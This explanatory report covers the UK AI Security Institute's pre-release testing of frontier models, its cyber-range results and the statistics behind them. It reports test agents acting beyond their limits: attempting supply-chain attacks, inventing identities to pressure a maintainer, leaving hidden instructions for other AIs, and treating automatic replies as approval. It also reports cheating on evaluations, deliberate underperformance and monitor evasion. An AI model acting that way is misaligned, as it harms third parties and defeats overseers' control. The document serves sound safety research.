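# Pre-release AI testing by national security institutes, and who in government assesses the longer-term risks

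## What is an AI security institute, and how does tactical risk differ from strategic risk?

An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and reports its findings to ministers, allied governments and the companies that built the models. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), opened in November 2023 and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation with this purpose. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States have similar bodies, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026.

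The institute works mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The set of frontier models changes quickly. GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was a frontier model in 2023, but by the spring of 2026 the model in the news was Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public, while there is still time to fix a fault or hold the model back.

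A test of this sort concerns one model. Governments also want to assess where the technology as a whole is going. In Britain, officials in other parts of central government do much of that work by writing intelligence assessments, making forecasts and keeping registers of national risks.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told the New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. That June Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, came into government to chair the foundation model taskforce (a foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses). Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that he found one AI researcher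 working for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute, and the taskforce became that institute.

A week later, MPs asked why the government needed its own testers. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies, said that companies were rushing to market, that they should not assess themselves, and that the science of evaluation was so young that there was a strong case for public funding. Matt Clifford, who had represented the Prime Minister in preparing the summit, added that companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* similarly argues that only governments can run national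 security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

That argument is strongest for weapons. Companies can test for many other risks, and OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before release. Clifford argued that OpenAI could delay because it had no serious rival at the time. A company with competitors close behind would go without customers for every month it spent testing.

At Bletchley, nine developers agreed to let governments test their next generation of models before release, but only for the most extreme risks. Clifford told the MPs that testers need the model in the same form the public will get it. That means a chat window if the company will sell it that way, or the full model if the company plans to let anyone download and alter it. He also said the agreement was "not a law" and that the companies could in theory withdraw from it the next day. By May 2024, Hogarth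 reported, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested at least one frontier model before its release.

### What the renaming changed

Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the UK's Labour government, renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks it would work on. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Bias and freedom of speech fell outside the institute's remit. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) assigned them to other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds work on discrimination by AI systems.

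The institute was meant to look beyond misuse by criminals and hostile states. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it should examine future risks as well as current ones, including the possibility that danger comes "from the models themselves" when people no longer direct them.

Kyle also maintained that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. The record of 2023 only partly supports them. Clifford told MPs that he regarded unacceptable bias in an AI system as a safety risk, and the institute's staff opened one of the summit's roundtables by demonstrating a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues in the conversation suggested that the user was working class. Bias was never central to the institute's work, but it was part of that work in 2023 and was dropped in 2025. The new name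 also makes the remit sound narrower than it is. In 2026 the institute still listed AI's influence on people's views and society's resilience as AI spreads through critical sectors among its research areas.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had a different complaint. When the government renamed the UK institute, it also announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interpreted this as a move towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own weaknesses would become a threat. The government had described a more limited purpose for the partnership, which was to assess the risks that frontier AI poses.

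### Money, staff and legal standing

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute said it had £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It had priority access to the government's research computing programme, worth over £1.5 billion, and could award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The New York Times put the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million for the year. At the exchange rate in that report, the British institute had nearly nine times as much. Its staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and many of them turned down far larger pay packages at AI companies.

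Most of the institute's money comes from the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years and gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That is part of a £2 billion AI settlement, which Highways Magazine reported runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it comes to about £60 million a year. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without stating over how many years.

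The institute is a research body inside government. It moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. It is not a regulator. It does not ban models, and developers do not need its permission to release them. The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their models. Ministers also distinguish the institute from regulation when they describe their policy. Westminster Brief recorded that in May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told MPs what the government was doing to make AI development responsible, and listed the institute's expertise and "regulation at the point of use" as separate items.

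Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised to go further, with binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, called on a government led by Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, to keep that promise. Since then, the institute's advisory role has grown. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards for the G20 countries to discuss, and Burnham has offered its expertise to companies for independent evaluation of their models, though companies can decline the offer.

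### Two kinds of question

Tactical risk assessment means judging what a particular model could do or enable, now or within months, with particular safeguards in place. Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from giving harmful help. Strategic risk assessment means judging how AI as a whole may change a country's risks over years, including through adversaries, markets and institutions.

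Whether a model can complete a network attack is a tactical question, which the AI Security Institute can answer by experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks worldwide. The institute had access and published its findings six days after the announcement, reporting significant improvement on simulations of attacks with many steps. One simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

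"How will AI change the cyber threat to the country by 2030?" is a strategic question. A yes to the tactical question doesn't answer it, because much also depends on who will have a dangerous model, and when. The institute has measured part of this. On cyber tasks, recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well as the closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself delays public access to similar cyber capabilities by months.

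Reports of real attacks provide evidence that model tests cannot. Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to Lynch and Corbett in *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. However, the number of reports can also rise because victims have started to look for signs of AI.

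Defenders get the same tools as attackers. The Treasury's October package included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's critical infrastructure, and attackers cannot exploit a weakness that defenders have repaired. Two analysts could therefore accept every number in the Mythos evaluation and still disagree about whether Britain will be more or less exposed in 2030. Anthropic also could not use a sound forecast for 2030 to decide which safeguard to repair this week.

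| | Tactical assessment | Strategic assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One model with its safeguards | The whole trajectory of AI, and how people and institutions respond to it |
| Time span | Now or within months | Years |
| Evidence | Experiments on the model | Trends across models, incidents, secret intelligence, economic data, expert judgement |
| Customer | The developer; security agencies | Ministers and the departments that plan and spend |
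| Product | An evaluation report; a list of faults to fix | An assessment, a set of scenarios, an entry in a risk register |
| Cyber example | Can this model complete a network attack? | How will AI change the cyber threat to the country by 2030? |

The distinction is analytical, and British ministers and officials do not appear to use the words "tactical" and "strategic" this way in public statements about AI. Hogarth came nearest in the progress report of May 2024. He wrote that evaluations test what models can do, but that many of the risks will come from how people deploy a model in a given setting, so the government must also ask whether society is resilient. Ministers have sometimes moved from one kind of question to the other without saying so. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders written about a week after the Mythos announcement, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) began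 with a new generation of models that can do work once reserved for rare experts, and concluded that the threat to every business was changing.

Tactical and strategic assessment differ first of all in what they assess. Whether a model on sale today could help someone make a biological weapon is a tactical question about a catastrophe. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* cites the NCSC's advice that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, which is a strategic judgement with a rather short horizon. Clifford and Mian both told the science committee in 2023 that people drew too sharp a line between short-term and long-term risks. Clifford said that 12 months is a long time in AI, and Mian that some supposedly long-term risks might not be long-term. They might have objected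 to separating tactical from strategic risk too, but they were addressing a dispute over which harms deserve attention, with bias and discrimination on one side and catastrophe on the other.

The distinction between tactical and strategic risk blurs in practice, because a laboratory that repeats its tests on each new model ends up with a trend. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 could manage cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with under a year of experience. In 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require ten years or more. On software tasks that take a person an hour, the success rate rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent. Each result is tactical, but a minister who reads the series will naturally extrapolate from it. Extrapolating to 2030 means assuming, without evidence from the tests, that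 progress will continue at this pace and that success on test tasks will carry over to real networks with defenders in them.

The institute itself now makes strategic judgements. In November 2026 its directors briefed the Prime Minister on the direction of AI as a whole in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that existing safety techniques had significant limitations. Testers can establish those limitations by experiment. The directors also concluded that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. That conclusion goes beyond what experiments can show, so they qualified it with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain".

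## What does the institute test before a model is released, and how?

The institute's testers cover more than the cyberattacks that made its work on Mythos famous. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) names six areas: cyber misuse, science that can be used for both medicine and weapons, crime, AI systems that act without human direction, AI's influence on people, and society's resilience as AI spreads. Other researchers at the institute attack the safeguards that developers build around their models.

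Depending on the test, the institute examines what a model can do when someone directs it to do harm, what it does when nobody has asked for harm, or how much work it takes to get past its safeguards. A reassuring result on one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a model may refuse every criminal who asks for help and still break into a stranger's computer to complete a legitimate task.

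### The test areas, and what would be worrying in each

The institute publishes more about its cyber tests than about its other tests. Its testers started in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Because each challenge tests only one skill, they then moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which a model attempts a whole attack. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticised the older challenges for being unrealistic and for leaving out the monitoring that a real defender would have.

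No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The concern is that a model could link many steps into one attack with little human help, so testers also look for the minimum human input that a model needs. Developers also set their own danger thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines the "Critical" level as the point at which a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach that level.

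The institute publishes far less about chemistry and biology, and its research agenda deliberately omits the details. The most important measure in this area is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have. A model that passes a biology exam may offer no extra help to someone with a search engine and a textbook. To measure uplift, researchers have to give the same task to people with the model and to people with only the internet. The agenda describes this design for cyber and crime.

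There is some published evidence of uplift in biology. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, by December 2025 models were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. The laboratory result is more serious because practical skill is harder to acquire than facts. It is still far from showing that a beginner could make a weapon, which would require completing many such tasks in a row, obtaining the right materials and avoiding detection.

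The institute has also begun to test safeguards for specialised biological software. In October 2026 AISI reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models that anyone can download. It found this effective and selective, but the protection might not last if someone trains the model further. In a second study, it tested whether AI coding agents (models connected to tools that they use over many steps) could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools is less useful.

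Testers measure safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and a universal jailbreak works for requests in general rather than just one. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported that the time the institute's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. That would discourage a casual user, but a determined professional could still spend that long.

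The specialists eventually found a weakness in every system they tested, though protection varied between companies. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes an exercise with 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one for every 29 attempts, and no model resisted them all. The figure of several hours depends on the attacker's methods. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a time measured with older methods may make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

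The most worrying test result would be a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The British and American institutes found something like this in 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and altering DNA and protein sequences when it had the right software. Jailbreaks that were already public defeated its safeguards in most cases.

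To test whether models would assist with crime, the institute and other parts of government wrote requests for technical help. Some were openly harmful, and others could have had an innocent purpose. Testers reworded and repeated the requests, sent them to various models, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or a substantial one. A high share of substantial replies suggests that the model has not learned to refuse. AISI acknowledged that this measures compliance with a single written message, while a real fraudster could keep the conversation going. In February 2026 the institute added a method for measuring how much models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

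Tests of autonomy concern the loss of human control over an AI system. The institute's researchers divide a broad ability, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into the smaller abilities it would require. By May 2025 they had built 50 tasks for self-copying, many with imitation websites and networks. In one, the model had to copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing an ordinary job, without a second model noticing. Success on one task is an early warning, but success on all the tasks for a broad ability would be much more serious, especially in a model that also acts against instructions. The institute therefore runs separate tests of whether models commit sabotage without being asked, for instance while helping with AI safety research.

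AISI's agenda for testing influence on people covers manipulation, persuasion, deception and influence that people do not notice. In December 2025, the journal *Science* published the institute's large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. In 2026, AISI found that the way a user phrases a message affects how much a model flatters or agrees with them. It also built a test of whether a system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks, covering five languages and both text and speech. Deciding what counts as dangerous is harder for influence than for cyber, since advertisers and politicians persuade people legitimately every day. A model that shifts opinions while hiding that it is an AI would be an obvious concern.

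### One evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute said in October 2024 that it chose models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. The developer supplies a particular version, often a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at some stage of its development. For tests of cyber ability, the institute usually switches off the developer's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, because they would hide what the underlying model can do. The safeguards then need separate tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 included tests of both cyber ability and safeguards.

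The institute can have little time for testing. It tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reported.

The institute works with the NCSC and other security partners to identify scenarios in which AI could do serious harm and the abilities a model would need in each. It then builds increasingly difficult tasks to test those abilities. In May 2025 it had more than 80 automated cyber tests, which run quickly enough to use before a release but often don't reveal everything a model can do. Teams of cyber and AI specialists therefore also test the model by hand, using it as a skilled attacker would.

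Getting a model to show its best performance, called elicitation, is a research problem in itself. Testers give the model tools, adjust its instructions and decide how much computing it may use, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI has shown that raising the token limit changes the measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve, and how fast frontier AI seems to advance. Mythos Preview was still improving on the cyber ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this when instructed to, and evade monitors designed to catch it.

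Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats gets the mark without showing the skill the task was meant to test. The institute's researchers now use software to search the transcripts, which record each step an agent took, and check how the model arrived at its answer.

Researchers interpret a model's scores by comparing them with what people can do. For cyber tasks, they estimate how many hours a human expert would need, or what level of experience the task requires. To measure uplift, which is how much the model improves people's performance, they compare beginners working with and without it and grade the work against a marking scheme written by specialists. They use the expert's time to judge how hard a task is and the beginners' improvement to judge who might become newly dangerous,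 so a strong result on one measure does not guarantee a strong result on the other.

A model's answers to the same task vary between runs, so testers repeat their runs. On its hardest capture-the-flag challenges, the institute averaged five runs per model, each with up to 50 million tokens. It has since released a tool that adds runs when a result is still uncertain and stops early once it is clear.

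After testing, the developer gets the findings so that it can fix faults before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint attacks on the company's safeguards against biological misuse, with quick feedback so that it could close the gaps (CAISI is the institute's American counterpart). Ministers and security agencies also see results, and the public sees some of them, sometimes after the model is on sale. The institute's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release.

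### Three successes in ten

The institute's best-known result comes from "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish the attack, but too few to show precisely how often it would. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never reached the end. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

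It is tempting to conclude that the model became twice as good in a month. But ten attempts are few, and luck affects each of them. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and worked out an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson method suits small samples. With x successes in n attempts, and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the formulas are:

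centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z / (n + z²) × √( x(n − x)/n + z²/4 )

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 4.92 / 13.84, or 35.5 per cent, and the half-width is 24.8 points, so the interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 in 10, the centre is 57.2 per cent and the half-width is 26.0 points, so the interval runs from about 31 to 83 per cent. The intervals overlap between about 31 and 60 per cent, so a single true rate of, say, 45 per cent is consistent with both results.

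Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the newer version were no better, and nine of the twenty attempts were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes between the versions about 37 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). A gap of three therefore isn't firm evidence of improvement. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, the institute would need around 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

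The newer version was probably better. Part of the evidence comes from the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April version never did. The April failure showed little about skill with industrial systems, though, because that version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

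The three successes in April showed that the model could complete the attack. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound, since a system that has done a task can do at least that much. Failures are less conclusive. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, but by the Wilson method its true success rate could be as high as 28 per cent.

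For security, the step from "never" to "sometimes" also matters more than the step from 30 to 60 per cent, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. At 11 per cent, the bottom of the confidence interval, the chance is still about two in three. These figures assume that nobody notices the failed attempts. Nobody could on this range, "The Last Ones", because it had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access. The confidence interval covers only chance variation between runs on this network, so it does not show how likely the model is to succeed on another.

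Outside observers disagree about the wider evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but not against the test result, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and an attacker with a capable model still needs a target and a way in.

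### A harder network

By the summer of 2026 the institute needed a harder range, because easy networks can't distinguish between the strongest models. It spent five months building "Zero Energy" with the American security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research and has a separate, better-protected research network. The attacker's goal is administrative control of that network. Unlike in "The Last Ones", the designers didn't plant a route for the attacker, and the NCSC found no complete route to the goal when it reviewed the design.

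The institute expected no public model to solve its hardest cybersecurity simulation in 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

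| Model | Range | Attempts finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74 to 100% |
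| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76 to 100% |

A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs on "Zero Energy" very probably has a high success rate on that network, but there are doubts about the network itself. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from their starting point, so they began further inside than the designers had intended. The range had automatic protection but no security team to respond. One of Windows' stronger defences was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest security updates, and there were no cloud services, which most real organisations use. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off.

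More computing, better tools or a human guide might also have raised the scores, which the institute regards as a minimum. Its researchers also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which none had done on earlier ranges. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the median run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He did not think the test proved that they could reliably do so against any well-protected organisation, or evade a good security team. His reading seems about right, especially since he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in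 AI's Offensive Capabilities*). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a separate tester, Irregular, also found a jump. On tasks against real, current software and hardware, the model succeeded at 63 per cent of easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When a test reached the live internet

In July 2026 the institute's researchers were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, in 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the researchers found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

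AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into the open-source project and invented several identities to press a real volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. Agents also sent harmful files and messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the agents had nearly succeeded, and that human alertness, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

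Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21 per cent, involved such actions. The runs were not independent, because one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by one agent. The 21 per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the model's general rate of misbehaviour.

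The agents had internet access because the institute had deliberately given it to them, not because they had escaped. The institute wanted them to be able to download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. The developers' cyber classifiers were off. OpenAI wrote that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the task had no solution within the permitted area. That can't fully explain the agents' behavior, since some went outside the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

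Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters. The institute said the behaviour was more severe than it had expected, but conceded much of the criticism. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. When the security team caught the traffic through general monitoring, the unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July.

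The companies had made comparable mistakes. In the same month, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet.

Afterwards the institute promised three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and the ranges will have finer controls on what an agent can reach. New monitoring will flag or block actions outside an evaluation's limits as they happen. Designers must assume that a capable model may overstep those limits, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. The institute also began to audit its earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and said it would ask METR, a research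 organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

The institute ran the "Zero Energy" tests offline and monitored the models separately to keep them within bounds, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The institute still needs to improve its checks on task design, because it did not catch the router mistake in "Zero Energy" during its own review.

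Offline testing has a price. A real attacker has the internet, and a model without it may look less capable than it is.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In response to the incident, the institute's researchers built a new test before GPT-6 Astra's release. It simulated a similar situation, with a difficult cyber task, earlier attempts that had failed, and an internet connection that someone seemed to have left open by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet by generating a response to each of Astra's actions.

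In September 2026, the institute reported that Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people will install, in 29.2 per cent of runs, on targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which it designed to block this kind of activity, were off during the tests.

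Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In a version of the test that OpenAI describes, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. That difference is too large to be due to chance. (The set-up differed from the one that produced the 29.2 per cent figure, so the results aren't directly comparable.) The result supports the institute's view that vague instructions contributed to the July incident, but a clear prohibition did not completely stop the behaviour.

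Astra often requested permission before acting and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never requested permission. Requesting permission first makes a system easier to supervise in one way, if a person is there to answer.

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more inclined to stay within the limits that people set. When the company simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with the institute's result, because everyday programming seldom gives a model a nearly impossible task with an open route around it. Astra may behave better on ordinary work and worse on tasks like that. The institute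 also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

The attack figures are hard to interpret because Astra frequently considered in its reasoning whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its surroundings are simulated, the 29.2 per cent figure is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly declared parts of their surroundings to be simulated and then acted outside their limits. The institute concluded that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and started further experiments to measure how much this suspicion affects its behaviour.

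The researchers could design this test only because a similar failure had already happened. The institute called the problem of spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question", according to Help Net Security.

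## Who decides whether the institute gets a model, and what follows from its findings?

The institute could run its simulation on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI had given it the model, which no British law required. The institute gets models through voluntary agreements with developers. In the autumn of 2026, ministers had to talk to the US government as well as the companies to keep those agreements working.

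### What the agreements provide

Under the agreements, developers let the institute test models before release, The Indian Express reported in October 2026. They usually also supply a version with the cyber classifiers switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get, and their engineers sometimes work directly with the testers. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If testers find a fault early, the developer still has time to retrain the model.

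The agreements have given the institute broad coverage, even though companies can stop cooperating at any time. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April, that the institute had tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In May, according to Westminster Brief, he told MPs that it was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models.

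Public accounts of the agreements mention no minimum testing period, and testing can be short. In its four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute could have completed only about six typical runs on the "Zero Energy" range if it ran them one after another. Testers can run attempts in parallel, but they still have little time to investigate unexpected results, and the developer has little time to act on them. A company can adjust a filter in a few days, but retraining a model usually takes much longer.

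The developer decides whether to hand over a model, which version to supply, and what to do about the findings. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while OpenAI released GPT-5.5, although the two models had similar test results. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute rated GPT-5.5 as the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and it seemed only slightly worse than Mythos Preview at carrying out a whole attack. The institute had no power to overrule OpenAI's decision, though the decision may have been reasonable, since OpenAI released the model with safeguards that the institute had also tested.

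### Where a finding goes

Developers can use the institute's findings to fix a model before releasing it. In March, in an answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. In April, in another answer with the same heading, he said that its findings led to "tangible changes" in models. He did not name a specific model, vulnerability or fix in either answer.

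OpenAI's 2025 account of joint work on its biological safeguards is more specific and is useful evidence that the process works, although the institute was testing OpenAI's own product.

Most of the institute's reports to developers stay private, so outsiders do not know what share of the faults a developer fixes, how serious the unfixed ones are, or whether a company has ever released a model against the institute's advice.

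Some of this secrecy is sensible. Anyone who reads a full description of a working jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes the fault, and companies would probably share less if they expected embarrassing publicity. Neither reason prevents the institute from publishing how many serious faults it reported in a year and how many of them the developers had fixed by release.

In his March answer, Narayan said that the institute also shares its findings with government departments to help them manage the risks to critical national infrastructure. The MP had asked how the institute systematically learns about incidents involving AI in that infrastructure. Narayan described information-sharing with AI companies, but he named no channel through which the operators of power stations or hospitals would report to the institute.

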